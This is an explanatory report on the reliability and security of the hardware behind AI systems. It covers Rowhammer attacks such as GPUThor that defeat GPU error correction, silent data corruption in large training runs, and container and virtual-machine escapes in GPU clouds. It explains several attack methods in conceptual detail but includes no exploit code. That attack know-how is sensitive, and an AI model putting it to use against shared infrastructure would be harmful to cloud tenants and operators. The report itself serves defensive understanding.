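| One | 0001 | Corrects the last bit | 0, which is correct |
| Two | 0011 | Finds a tie and reports an error | None |
| Three | 0111 | "Corrects" the first bit | 1, which is wrong |

The last case is the most dangerous because the program receives a wrong value with no warning. It happens because the two valid patterns, 0000 and 1111, are four flips apart. After three flips, the data is one flip away from the wrong pattern, so the hardware flips the remaining bit.

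Real codes use far fewer extra bits, but they have the same limit. Nvidia does not disclose its error-correcting code, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer in *GPUThor*, from the errors they saw, that the cards they studied store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. Such a code can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte chunk and detect two, but three flips in the same chunk can leave the data wrong while being reported as a successful repair.

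ECC is usually good enough for accidental errors, which seldom flip several bits in one chunk. But an attacker can look for chunks with several cells that are prone to flipping. Researchers had already used Rowhammer to get past ECC in ordinary computer memory, on DDR3 in 2019 and DDR4 in 2025, so there was reason to doubt that ECC would protect GPUs.

The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes a July 2025 notice in which Nvidia said the Toronto researchers had shown that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem." This was true of their attack, GPUHammer, which produced only eight bit flips, each in a different row. But the researchers had explicitly left attacks on cards with ECC switched on for future work.

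### GPUThor

The same group published that work in August 2026. They found that earlier attacks wasted most of their effort on decoy rows, and that the GPU merged many repeated requests into one. Fixing both problems produced far more flips. The table gives the rates for each attack with ECC off.

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
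| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

These rates are extrapolations. GPUHammer's figure of 16 comes from eight flips in half a gigabyte, and the GPUThor figures also come from four banks on each card. For comparison, the paper cites a rate of up to 550,000 for a leading attack on DDR4.

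A short calculation shows why the number of flips matters so much to ECC. Suppose that n flips fall at random among m chunks of memory. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of flips, and each pair has a chance of 1/m of landing in the same chunk. The expected number of double flips is therefore

n(n − 1) / 2m

A bank of the A6000 has about 8.4 million 16-byte chunks. GPUHammer found an average of two flips per bank, so the chance of a double flip, meaning two flips in the same chunk, was about one in 8.4 million. ECC held against GPUHammer because flips were so scarce. GPUThor averaged 14,311 flips per bank. Dividing the number of possible pairs of flips by the number of chunks gives about 12 double flips per bank, or 49 in four banks, and Lin and colleagues found 53. GPUThor produced about 7,000 times as many flips as GPUHammer, which made double flips roughly a hundred million times as likely.

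Across all four cards, the researchers counted 387 double flips, which ECC can detect but not repair, and two triple flips, which it can miss. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. These counts also come from tests with ECC off, so they show which errors ECC would have had to handle.

The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. They had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that gave customers no way to turn ECC on, so tenants there could not have followed Nvidia's advice. On the A6000 with ECC on, hammering four banks produced 94 uncorrectable errors, about one per hour of hammering, and one silent error.

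Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the card and makes the card unusable until someone resets it. If a reset takes 18 minutes, as a study of cloud GPUs suggests, an attacker who keeps hammering could keep the machine offline for about five and a half hours a day. The card also replaces damaged rows with spare ones, but each bank has only eight spares. After nine errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours to produce, the A6000 marked itself as defective and eligible for replacement. A dishonest owner could use this to get a new card under warranty.

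The silent error followed the pattern of the four-copy code. Three bits flipped, ECC changed a fourth, and the card recorded a routine correction. Lin and colleagues used this error to gain root access to the host while both ECC and the IOMMU were on.

They also found a way to use double flips, even though ECC detects them. After the card detects such an error, programs already running on it can keep using the corrupted data for about ten milliseconds, which was long enough to gain root access if the IOMMU was off. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in suitable places. Finding and preparing the flips took about four days on that card, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

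These results show that ECC does not always stop Rowhammer on GPUs, but they are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on other cards. The only attack known to defeat both ECC and the IOMMU relied on one silent error on one card.

### Which chips are at risk

All of these attacks require running a program on the GPU, so someone who only types questions into a chatbot cannot carry them out. The attacker could be another tenant on a shared card, or someone who has slipped hostile code into software that the owner runs. The demonstration of root access with ECC on assumed the second case, with only one user on the card.

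GPUThor produced bit flips on four models of Nvidia workstation card, all from the 2020 Ampere generation with GDDR6 memory. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) states that the attack gains root access on all four with ECC on, but the researchers showed this only on the A6000. They found no flips on several other GDDR6 cards, including the A10, L4 and L40.

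Results from other teams suggest that the problem affects more than four models. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that most of the 25 GPUs tested with GDDR6 memory were vulnerable. GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on one of them, the RTX 3060, a consumer card. Cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory resisted the attacks.

The largest AI models run mainly on data-centre accelerators, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips. None of these studies flipped a bit in a GPU's HBM. GPUHammer found no flips on the A100, an accelerator with HBM2e, and GPUThor found none on the A30, which has HBM2. Nvidia has also said that GPUThor's methods produced no flips on cards with HBM2e.

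These results are less reassuring than they seem. The technique that found no flips on the A100 in 2025 had found only eight on the A6000, where GPUThor later found about 57,000 in the same number of banks. Rowhammer can also flip bits in HBM. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests on HBM2 chips in which flips began after a row was opened about 20,000 times, which is not much higher than the A6000's threshold. Some HBM also has ECC built into the memory chips, which makes attacks harder but can also hide single flips from researchers.

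The published GPUHammer and GPUThor tests did not include HBM3, the memory in Nvidia's H100 accelerator. Newer accelerators can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which limits the harm to other users. But Lin and colleagues point out that the A100 and its successors still use ECC of about the same strength, so a triple flip could get past it if an attacker could produce one. Whether this is possible on the A100 is an open question, as The Next Web says, and an attacker would first have to find a way to flip any bits in its memory.

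### Nvidia's response and possible fixes

The researchers told Nvidia about GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and kept it secret until August at the company's request. Nvidia published a new notice on 21 August. OSG (2026), which runs a shared pool of computers for scientists, summarises the notice for the people who maintain those machines. According to the summary, operators should turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review how they share GPUs. Nvidia recommends its data-centre products where security matters more. OSG says that operators should not rely on ECC alone and that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem. GPUThor has no CVE, so an operator who checks only the public catalogue would miss it.

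In the notice, Nvidia clearly backs away from its July 2025 position, but its advice on the IOMMU may still be too optimistic. It says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host that the researchers demonstrated. That is true of the double-flip attack, which needed the IOMMU to be off, but the silent triple-flip attack worked with it on, by exploiting the driver's unchecked values as GPUBreach had done.

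Nvidia could fix that part in software. Lin and colleagues propose that the driver check everything from the GPU and keep page tables in a separate region of memory, away from rows that users can hammer. Neither change would stop an attacker from corrupting another user's weights. Preventing that would take stronger ECC, or memory that counts how often programs open each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Both need new hardware, and stronger ECC would use more memory and bandwidth.

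Owners of the affected cards can avoid sharing them between tenants who do not trust each other, though this makes each card more expensive to rent out. They can also monitor how many errors ECC corrects, since a sudden rise may be a sign of hammering. But Lin and colleagues found that the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising.

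## Whether the hardware computes correctly

A program can get a wrong answer even when memory keeps every bit intact, because the circuits that do the arithmetic may be faulty. Silent data corruption is a wrong result that the hardware doesn't flag as an error. It can happen without an attacker, when a tiny manufacturing defect or wear from use causes a chip to occasionally miscalculate. The program then continues with the wrong number.

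### How a chip gets a calculation wrong

A processor calculates by passing signals through transistors, and each signal has to arrive before the next tick of the chip's clock. A slightly weak transistor may delay a signal, and the circuit may then record the wrong bit. Whether this happens can depend on the temperature, the chip's age and the numbers in the calculation, because signals take different paths for different numbers. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) explains that the error is silent if the defect lies in a part of the circuit without error-checking logic. ECC does not help, because it preserves whatever number the circuit sends to memory, even if it is wrong.

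The first reports from very large fleets of computers came out in 2021. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar et al., 2021) describes how Facebook, now Meta, lost files while decompressing them. The program computed each file's size and skipped the file if the result was zero. On one machine, one core (an independent processor within the chip) always computed the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. The same core got 1.1^52 right, and the machine's logs showed no fault. Engineers narrowed 430,000 lines of machine instructions down to 60 that reproduced the error. After testing hundreds of thousands of machines, the company had found hundreds of faulty processors.

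Google found its first faulty processor cores after a harmless change to a software library made its servers run some rare instructions more often. A few machines then began to give wrong answers. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju and colleagues, 2021) calls such cores "mercurial". *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post that quotes the Google paper at length, says there are a few per several thousand machines. One core encrypted data incorrectly but made the matching mistake when decrypting it, so a test on that core alone would have passed. Decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish.

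### Why factory tests miss faulty chips

Chip makers aim for at most 100 defective parts per million in commercial products, according to Computer Architecture Today, but operators of large fleets find about 1,000 faulty devices per million. One reason for the gap is that nobody can test every input. An operation on two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a single temperature would take about 585 years at a billion inputs per second.

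Another reason is that many faulty chips work correctly when they leave the factory. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Tests before deployment had caught only 25% of the faults. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually got worse.

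Faults can also affect only some number formats. Zheng and colleagues tested matrix multiplication on four of the GPUs in several formats. All four gave wrong results in at least one 32-bit or 64-bit format but correct results in the two 16-bit formats, which are common in AI training, so a test that used only 16-bit numbers would have missed the faults.

Even the right test may have to run many times. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run differed from the rest. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 150 such runs to have a 95% chance of catching a GPU that fails in one run out of 50. Lei and colleagues traced the fault to one multiplication whose correct result was −8.58 × 10^20. The GPU occasionally returned almost zero, a large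 number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

### How often large training runs stop

Most failures in a training run are not silent. A GPU crashes or a cable fails, and the run stops. Meta's Llama 3 run, mentioned earlier, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's own report, also counts 47 planned ones, which makes 466 in all. Since 54 days are 1,296 hours, the average time between unexpected interruptions was

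1,296 / 419 ≈ 3.1 hours

Later papers, including Zheng and colleagues' and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), often describe 2.78 hours as the interval between hardware failures. But that figure comes from dividing the length of the training period by all 466 interruptions, including planned maintenance. Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, or roughly one every four hours.

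Some of Meta's percentages are also wrong. The report lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the unexpected total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. All the GPU-related causes add up to 268, which is 64% of the total, not the 58.7% in the text. The counts do sum to 419, so the interval of 3.1 hours is still correct.

With 16,384 GPUs, 3.1 hours between interruptions works out to about 50,700 GPU-hours each, so a single GPU would stop the run about once in six years. At the same rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour:

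50,700 / 100,000 ≈ 0.5 hours

If interruptions are independent, the chance of getting through a full hour without one is then about 14%.

This extrapolation is rough, because failure rates per GPU vary a lot between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs at Meta. Scaling down from Llama 3 predicts about 50 hours. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a projection from Meta's production clusters of one failure every 14 minutes on 131,072 GPUs. The Llama 3 rate gives one every 23 minutes.

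Meta attributed only six of the 419 interruptions to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. These figures include only errors that somebody noticed, so the true numbers are probably higher. ByteDance later ran software that looks for silent errors during training and found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million, compared with Meta's one per 3.5 million. Meta might have missed about half its silent errors, but the two companies' hardware and ways of counting also differ.

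A crash delays training, but the operator knows about it and the weights in the last checkpoint are still good. A silent error can change the model, because all the GPUs pool their results at every step and a wrong number from one of them goes into the update that every copy of the model receives.

### Training the same model on healthy and faulty machines

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured how such errors affect a model. A cloud provider lent them 15 servers that had failed its tests for silent errors, along with 15 healthy ones. They trained the same model on a faulty and a healthy server at the same time, using software that performed every operation in a fixed order. Healthy servers gave identical results, so any difference between the paired servers had to come from the faulty hardware.

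To see how much damage a single step could do, they compared the gradients, which are the computed changes that training should make to the weights. After each step they copied the healthy server's weights to the faulty one, so that errors could not build up. If g is the correct gradient and g′ is the faulty server's, the relative error is

‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

where the bars denote the overall size of a list of numbers. The worst value on any server was 5.1%. Individual numbers inside the calculation were sometimes wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, but they were rare enough to have little effect on the total.

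The researchers then let the errors accumulate. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training data, was almost the same on every server, but the weights on the faulty servers drifted steadily away from the correct ones. One server made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights also began to drift quickly. On most servers the drift was about equally fast, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues think an error only slightly changes the course of training, and that the training process itself then increases the difference between the faulty and correct weights.

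A model with different weights is not necessarily worse. The researchers also further trained a finished model, Mistral 7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions, using the faulty servers and a healthy one. Most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's model, and these models' answers differed from its answers by no more than reshuffling the training data would cause.

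The exception was a server called Node 6, whose model scored zero on one set of questions where the healthy server's model scored 90.8%, because the loss had jumped shortly before training ended. On two other servers the loss jumped in the middle of training, and the models recovered. The size of a server's errors in the gradient test was a poor predictor of the damage to its trained model. Node 6 had been one of the milder cases in that test, with a worst error of 0.4%, while the server with the 5.1% error produced a model that scored 90.6%.

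These experiments probably exaggerate the harm in one respect, because a faulty server did all of the work, whereas in a large run it would do a small fraction. They may understate it in another, because the models were small and the runs were short. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real faulty hardware, reports that larger models produced invalid numbers during training. It also reports that the impact depends strongly on how stable the training is, which agrees with the explanation from Ma and colleagues.

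### What later studies add

Faulty servers are hard to get, so other researchers deliberately flip bits in healthy ones. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao did this in the matrix multiplications of models with up to 1.3 billion weights. When they tested individual bit positions, only flips in the exponent made the model measurably worse. Errors did the most harm in the backward pass, the part of each training step that computes the gradient. The effects of errors in the forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, mostly faded.

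Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) partly disagree in *TrainSDC*. They found that forward-pass errors caused lasting changes if they hit the calculations that determine how strongly each token influences the others. Both groups chose which errors to inject, but little is known about the error patterns that real data-centre GPUs produce (*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, 2026). The faulty hardware at ByteDance is therefore better evidence of what operators will run into.

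In one case at ByteDance, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. In six, the loss jumped at different steps, and at least two others showed nothing unusual. A software bug would normally appear at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually found a defective GPU. In another case, a GPU miscounted some data, and the program later crashed in code that was correct. Zheng and colleagues say that engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug that doesn't exist.

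### When the chips work and the answers are still wrong

Models can also give worse answers even when all the chips work correctly. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three software faults that had degraded its Claude models for several weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

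The earliest fault was in routing. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread requests among servers made this worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, 16% of Sonnet 4's requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

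On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips made some very unlikely tokens likely. A few people who asked questions in English got Thai characters in the middle of the answer.

The last fault came from a compiler, the program that translates developers' code into instructions for the chip. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software discards the unlikely ones before choosing. Anthropic's code used a 16-bit number format, bfloat16, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Bfloat16 stores 0.4 as roughly 0.4004. As a simplified example, if one part of the program records the highest probability as 0.4004 and another part stores the same token's probability in 32 bits as 0.4, the token falls below the maximum and the software discards it, even though it is the most likely one.

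In December 2024, Anthropic noticed the most probable token disappearing and added a workaround. In August 2025, it fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones. The error depended on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on.

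The company's evaluations missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the scores were too noisy. For a model that normally gets 80% of a 500-question test right, chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points from one test to another. If 0.8% of requests go wrong, the score falls by at most 0.8 points, even if all those answers are useless. An evaluation that doesn't send its questions through the same routing as customers' requests would not show even that drop.

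Users complained, but they reported different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since built more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also switched to an exact but slightly slower method for finding the most probable tokens.

### Screening

Operators test chips before putting them to work and at intervals afterwards. Small tests can run alongside customers' work, but longer ones take the machine out of service. Meta runs and recommends both kinds (Meta, 2022). Its small tests found 70% of the known corruptions within 15 days, according to The Cyber Post. The longer tests took six months to find the same corruptions, but also found others.

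Estimates of how well screening works on GPUs vary widely, even within ByteDance. Lei and colleagues say that Nvidia's diagnostic tools detect about 70% of faulty GPUs and take over eight hours to find one. Zheng and colleagues say that standard synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. The two figures may refer to different tests and different sets of GPUs. If one GPU in a thousand is faulty, a cluster of 16,384 has about 16 faulty GPUs. Screening would miss around five of them by Lei and colleagues' estimate and around ten by Zheng and colleagues'.

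### Repeating the calculation

The most direct check is to run the same computation on two different chips and compare the results. Checking all of a training run this way would double its cost. Ma and colleagues suggest a cheaper version. Large runs train many copies of the model in parallel on different data, so an operator could add one spare copy that repeats the work of a different copy at each step. With 100 copies, this adds about 1% to the cost and checks each copy once every 100 steps. It would soon expose a GPU that makes an error at every step. If a GPU makes an error only once in 10,000 steps, the check would coincide with an error about once in a million steps, which is close to the full length of Meta's 1.2-million-step training schedule for Llama 3.

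Comparing results works only if healthy chips agree exactly. Normally they don't, because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and so does adding another 4. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,010. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so ByteDance fixes the order. Zheng and colleagues found that fixing the order changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

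When something looks wrong, ByteDance replays the suspect steps with the original data. It splits the cluster into two groups that do identical work and compares hashes of their results. More frequent comparisons locate the fault more precisely but take much longer:

| Where the software compares results | Added running time | What engineers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Where GPUs exchange data | 4.3% | Which GPU is faulty |
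| After each layer of the model | 36.6% | Which GPU, and roughly which operation |
| After every operation | 683.9% | Which GPU, operation and result |

Heavy monitoring also changed the timing on the chips, which made some errors less frequent. Replay is impractical for catching the rarest faults, since some GPUs repeated their error only once in 100 million replays. Replay would not have caught Anthropic's routing fault either, because two healthy servers with the same wrong setup can produce the same output.

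### Checksums

A checksum can test a matrix multiplication without repeating it. To check that C is the product of matrices A and B, the computer adds up each row of C. It also adds up each row of B and multiplies A by the resulting column of sums. The two answers should match, since

(A × B) × 1 = A × (B × 1)

where 1 stands for a column of ones. For example, if A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip computed 23 in place of 22, the first row would add up to 42 and reveal the error. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns takes n^3 multiplications, and the check takes only n^2 more.

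In practice, rounding in 16-bit arithmetic often makes the two answers differ slightly even on a healthy chip. The software therefore has to tolerate small differences, which lets small errors through. One of ByteDance's faulty GPUs was typically off by less than 0.001. Checksums also don't cover the many operations that are not matrix multiplications. Checksums did not reliably detect errors when Ma and colleagues tried them on their faulty servers.

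Lei and colleagues got better results by treating a checksum only as a first warning. Their system keeps the sums at higher precision than the 16-bit results, and it repeats a suspicious calculation later, when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It also uses results that training already computes twice to save memory. On jobs with around 10,000 GPUs, it slowed training by 0.86% and caught the 18 incidents mentioned earlier, which came from 13 faulty GPUs. Most had triggered no alarm in the training software. ByteDance knows of one error that the system missed, but its other methods of finding errors are weak, so the system may have missed more.

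### Checkpoints

Saving checkpoints takes time, so an operator has to decide how often to do it. Suppose each save pauses training for c minutes, the operator saves every T minutes, and interruptions come every M minutes on average. An interruption wastes half an interval of work on average, so the fraction of time lost is about

c/T + T/(2M)

The fraction of time lost is smallest when the interval between saves is T = √(2cM), where c is the time a save takes and M is the average time between interruptions. The loss is then √(2c/M). If a save takes one minute and interruptions come every 3.1 hours, the operator should save about every 19 minutes and will lose about 10% of the time. If interruptions come every half hour, the best interval is about 8 minutes and the loss is about 26%. Real systems can reduce the loss by saving in the background. Meta kept the total time lost on Llama 3, including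 restarts, below 10%.

To recover from a silent error, the operator also has to know which checkpoint is still good. Altenbernd and colleagues propose watching for suspicious updates and immediately redoing the last step, which worked for the temporary faults they simulated. But the loss can look normal long after the first wrong number. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a fault shows up in only one of 10,000 replays, ten or more checkpoints may be corrupt by the time anyone sees a difference in the loss. An operator who keeps only the most recent few would have no good checkpoint to restore.

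## Whether cloud customers are kept apart

Even a chip that keeps its memory intact and calculates correctly is unsafe to rent if another customer can reach the data on it. Cloud providers therefore use containers or virtual machines to separate customers on the same server, and network partitions to separate customers on different servers. They are also supposed to clear each server before the next customer gets it. Customers who rent whole servers don't have to rely on containers or virtual machines, but they usually still share a network, and someone else may have used the server before them.

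### Containers

All the containers on a server share one kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs go through the kernel to open a file or send data, so it can limit each container to its own files and processes. This uses few computing resources because the server runs only one operating system. But a flaw in the shared kernel can remove the separation between all the containers at once. After a kernel flaw called Copy Fail was disclosed, E2B advised customers of container-based services to ask whether one tenant could have written into another's cached files before the patch. E2B competes with those services and says its own was unaffected.

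Containers that use GPUs have an additional weakness. Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives them access to the chip through a helper program that has wide powers over the host server. The helper runs while the container is starting, before the container's restrictions are all in force, and handles files from the container image, the package that the customer supplies.

In 2024, Wiz found a flaw in this process, CVE-2024-0132. The helper checked that the files it was about to attach to the container came from inside the container. But it checked all the files before attaching any of them, and attaching one file could change where the next one led. A specially built image could pass the check and then make the helper attach the host's entire file system. The container had read-only access to those files, but it could still send commands to the program that starts containers, and so take over the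 host.

Nvidia released a patch, but its security team later found the fix incomplete. Wiz withheld the technical details until a second patch was ready. The flaw also affected gVisor, Google's stricter system for isolating containers, although the last step of the attack did not work unchanged on some versions of Linux. Wiz estimated that more than 35% of cloud environments used the vulnerable software. Amazon had to update the system images for its managed container service (Wiz, 2024).

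Ben-Sasson and Riancho tried the flaw on two live services. At Replicate, which runs customers' models, they escaped from their container and found the password to a central queue that carried other customers' prompts and the models' answers. An attacker could have read these or interfered with them. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service they found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which gave access to customers' models, source code and secrets. In both cases the escape itself exposed only one server, but the damage could have spread much further because that server held credentials that worked across the service.

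A second flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, was simpler. As Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains, one of the toolkit's helpers inherited settings from the customer's image, and one of those settings could make it run code from the image with full control of the host. The attack needed only three lines of configuration and a small program. Wiz reported the flaw through a hacking contest in May 2025, and Nvidia published a fix in July.

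Wiz, which sells cloud security, estimated that this flaw affected 37% of cloud environments (The Hacker News, 2025). That figure probably includes many companies that run only their own containers and so face much less risk. The CVE record includes a US government assessment that nobody had exploited the flaw (MITRE, 2025). But the assessment was made the day after Wiz published the details, so it is weak evidence about what happened later.

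Both flaws arose because the toolkit's developers gave a program power over the whole server and then let it rely on files or settings that a customer controlled. Wiz concludes that containers should never be the only barrier between customers, and recommends adding at least one stronger one, such as a virtual machine.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a tenant who compromises that kernel gains control only of a machine they already rent. To reach other tenants, they have to compromise the hypervisor or another part of the host. Many clouds use KVM, a hypervisor built into the Linux kernel.

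Public accounts of escapes through KVM itself used to be rare. *An EPYC escape* (jake, 2021) reports that Felix Wilhelm of Google's Project Zero published one that year and believed it was the first that did not depend on flaws in the programs around KVM. Between July and November 2026, researchers published at least four flaws that let a virtual machine reach its Linux host. In each case, the attacker must already control a virtual machine on the server, as any paying customer does.

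| Flaw | Published | Other conditions | What researchers showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Januscape | July 2026 | Nested virtualization switched on | An escape to the host in a Google hacking contest |
| Zapscape | August 2026 | Nested virtualization switched on | Commands run on the host with full control |
| PwnEscape | October 2026 | None reported | Host memory read on a live service; control of the host only in a laboratory |
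| CVE-2026-99312 | November 2026 | Nested virtualization switched on and an AMD processor | 127 GB of host memory read on a live service; memory changed only on the researchers' own server |

Nested virtualization lets customers run virtual machines inside their own virtual machine. CVE-2026-99312 is a flaw in how KVM handles this. KVM uses a page table to confine each virtual machine to its own part of the host's memory, and the processor finds this table through a stored address, called a pointer. When a certain reset signal stopped an inner virtual machine, KVM failed to restore the outer machine's pointer, which then led to a page of memory that the kernel had already released. Once the kernel reused that page, the customer could fill it with false entries, which the processor treated as the real table. The Rowhammer attacks on GPUs also took over a page table, but they had to flip a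 bit first.

Oren Yomtov of Terra Security tested the flaw from a virtual machine he rented from DigitalOcean. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that he could access about 127 GB of the server's memory, which on a shared server can include the memory of other customers' virtual machines. The researchers did not try to change anything in that memory. They did write 32 bytes into the host kernel's memory on their own server, which strongly suggests that an attacker could have taken control.

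DigitalOcean patched its servers without interrupting customers. Many other providers in the researchers' survey were safe because they had not enabled nested virtualization on AMD machines. Linux's security team rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10, but the Linux company Red Hat gave it a preliminary 5.6 because it considered only the risk of crashes. That lower rating is hard to reconcile with the test on DigitalOcean. Nobody has reported an attack, but there is no guidance on how to detect past attacks.

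The flaw came from a 2022 security patch for a different problem with nested virtualization. The patch changed how KVM handled a reset but missed the pointer, and the mistake stayed in the kernel for almost four years. Januscape was much older, at 16 years, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*. Unlike CVE-2026-99312, it affected both Intel and AMD hosts, according to the researcher's report on the mailing list oss-sec. The University of Michigan explains that nested virtualization makes KVM fall back on older code for managing memory, which contained the bug. The Hacker News (2026) places Zapscape in the same part of KVM. A provider that switched off nested virtualization would have avoided all three flaws, but some customers want that feature.

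The PwnEscape vulnerability was in a different part of Linux, the host's networking code. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found it in a contest run by Vercel, which rents out isolated environments for running code. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that an attacker in a virtual machine could read about 32 bytes of the host's memory with each specially made packet, and could keep sending packets. Vercel confirmed the leak on its live service but said no report in the contest showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets. On Yibelo's own machines, two packets were enough to crash a host, and he eventually gained full control of one.

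Yibelo says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning in his search, so the run of escapes in 2026, like the rise in CVEs, may be partly due to flaws becoming easier to find. The four flaws refute the assumption that attackers can't escape a virtual machine. But virtual machines still seem to be a much stronger barrier than containers, because three of the four escapes depended on an optional feature, while the toolkit flaws worked on ordinary GPU servers.

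### Tests of 25 GPU clouds

Even when the software has no flaws, a provider can undo the separation between customers by configuring the software badly. The most detailed public evidence comes from Nanos and colleagues, who tested 32 clusters from 25 GPU providers between April and July 2026. The providers gave them access as customers. The researchers audited the clusters' configuration and used AI models to help build demonstrations of some of the weaknesses. Some of the published flaws they used were more than three years old.

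Several of the problems involved networks. Tenants may share the switches of an InfiniBand network, so the operator separates them with partition keys, which control which devices can see each other. A default partition contains every device, so the operator has to remove each tenant from it as well as give the tenant its own partition.

One provider had left the default partition active. From their own cluster, the researchers could see 532 hostnames and other network endpoints, some of which identified other customers, and they stopped the test there. An attacker could use such a list to choose a target, though it does not give access to anyone's data. The test appears to date from November 2025, before the main round, and the provider later said it had fixed the keys by the end of that year. At another provider, the researchers saw 80 machines they should not have seen, while their own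 four machines could not reach one another. That provider said it had handed over the cluster in a hurry, before finishing its setup.

A third provider gave each tenant a dashboard showing how its machines were performing. The dashboard displayed only the tenant's own data, but it fetched that data with a key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements, so anyone who used the key directly could see the other tenants' data too. Those tenants included banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. The data that Nanos and colleagues list covers customers' use of their machines, such as how busy the GPUs were, what projects were called and how many requests a model served. It includes no prompts or weights, though even project names may be sensitive for an intelligence agency.

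In the most serious case, one tenant could take over another. The provider used Kubernetes, which manages containers across many servers, and its tenants shared both the servers and the software that controlled them. The provider relied on a product to separate the tenants, but the product's makers recommend against sharing servers this way. Much of the software was more than two years old, the network did not block traffic between tenants by default, and the program that manages containers on each server was reachable from the internet. Nanos and colleagues found three possible routes into another tenant's system. They built a demonstration of one in an afternoon and ran code on a second tenant they also owned.

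One of the real tenants on that cluster sold access to AI models. An attacker could have read its users' prompts and changed the answers. Some of those users probably run coding agents that run commands from a model's answer without asking the user, so an altered answer could have led to an attack on their computers. The provider fixed the problems after several reminders over a few months, mostly by updating its software and following the product's instructions.

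In other tests, a second barrier limited the damage. At several providers, the researchers could still exploit CVE-2025-23266 about a year after Nvidia had fixed it. They escaped from their container and gained full control of its host, but the host was itself a virtual machine. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine, so the tests don't show how strong that barrier was.

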